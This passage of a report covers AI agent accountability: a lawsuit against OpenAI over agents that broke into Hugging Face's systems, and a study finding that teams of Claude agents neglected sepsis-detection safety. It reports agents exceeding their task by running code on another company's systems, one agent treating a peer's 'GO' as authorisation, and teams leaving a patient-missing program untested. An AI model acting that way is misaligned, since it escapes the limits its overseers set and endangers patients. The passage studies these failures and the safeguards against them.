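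*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit seems to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. A spokesperson pointed to the reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. The reply has some merit. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major companies, and firms that disclose nothing avoid this kind of attention. But OpenAI may still have handled a common problem badly, and the court will have to decide whether it did.

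The case may settle less about agents in general than it seems to, because OpenAI both created and operated these agents, so the court doesn't need to divide responsibility between the two roles. It would face a harder question if a hospital had rented one company's model and run it in another company's harness, and each of the three could show that one of the others had left out a safeguard.

### Responsibility inside a team of agents

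A similar gap can open among the agents themselves. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine agents running on the same model. In each team, a project manager divided the job into eight parts, one for each coder.

One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000, but it couldn't do both. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Even treating only those 27 and discharging the other 73 would cost an average of (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide which goal to prioritize.

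Teams gave up more safety than single agents. The share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams with Claude Mythos Preview and 36 points lower with Opus 4.7. On a second job, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A developer's tests of a single agent are therefore weak evidence of how a team will behave, and so is a good result from a team on a different job.

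Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the gap on the sepsis job to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to someone else. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients, or try to fix it when they did notice. Once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours, the single agent's average advantage shrank from 24 points to 4. The link between these behaviours and the gap was much weaker for the recommender.

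The coders were mostly doing what they had been told, but nobody had assigned responsibility for the safety of the whole program. Developers train agents to stay within an assigned task, and an agent that rewrites other people's work uninvited can also cause harm.

Several obvious remedies did not work reliably, including a group chat and having agents review one another's code, even when the reviewers were asked to consider safety. On the sepsis job, telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for the whole system didn't close the gap either. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, helped more. The most dependable arrangement combined a safety lead with a document in which the project manager set out safety requirements before dividing the work.

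| Sepsis job | Average gain over the ordinary team (percentage points) | Share of the gain explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 84% |
| Team with safety document | 15 | 6% |
| Team with safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Team with both | 32 | 62% |

The document seems to have worked differently from the lead, by making each coder more cautious about its own part. A builder can add both the document and the lead through prompts, but a lead that may change every file can do more damage if it makes a mistake or follows a prompt injection. Giving it that authority conflicts with the usual advice to give each agent as little access as possible.

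Anthropic's fellowship programme supported the study, which used only Claude models. Another Claude model judged whether agents had tested or ignored a problem. The study also treated the single agent's choice as the standard, although some hospitals might choose differently.

Some agents in the July break-in also let others decide for them, though the agents were not an organised team. OpenAI describes one that paused after recognising that running code on Hugging Face's systems was outside its task. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued. Other agents refused to take part, but none had the authority to stop the rest.

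OpenAI has since changed which of its staff can stop a run. It is writing clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who may approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, it expects on-call staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.
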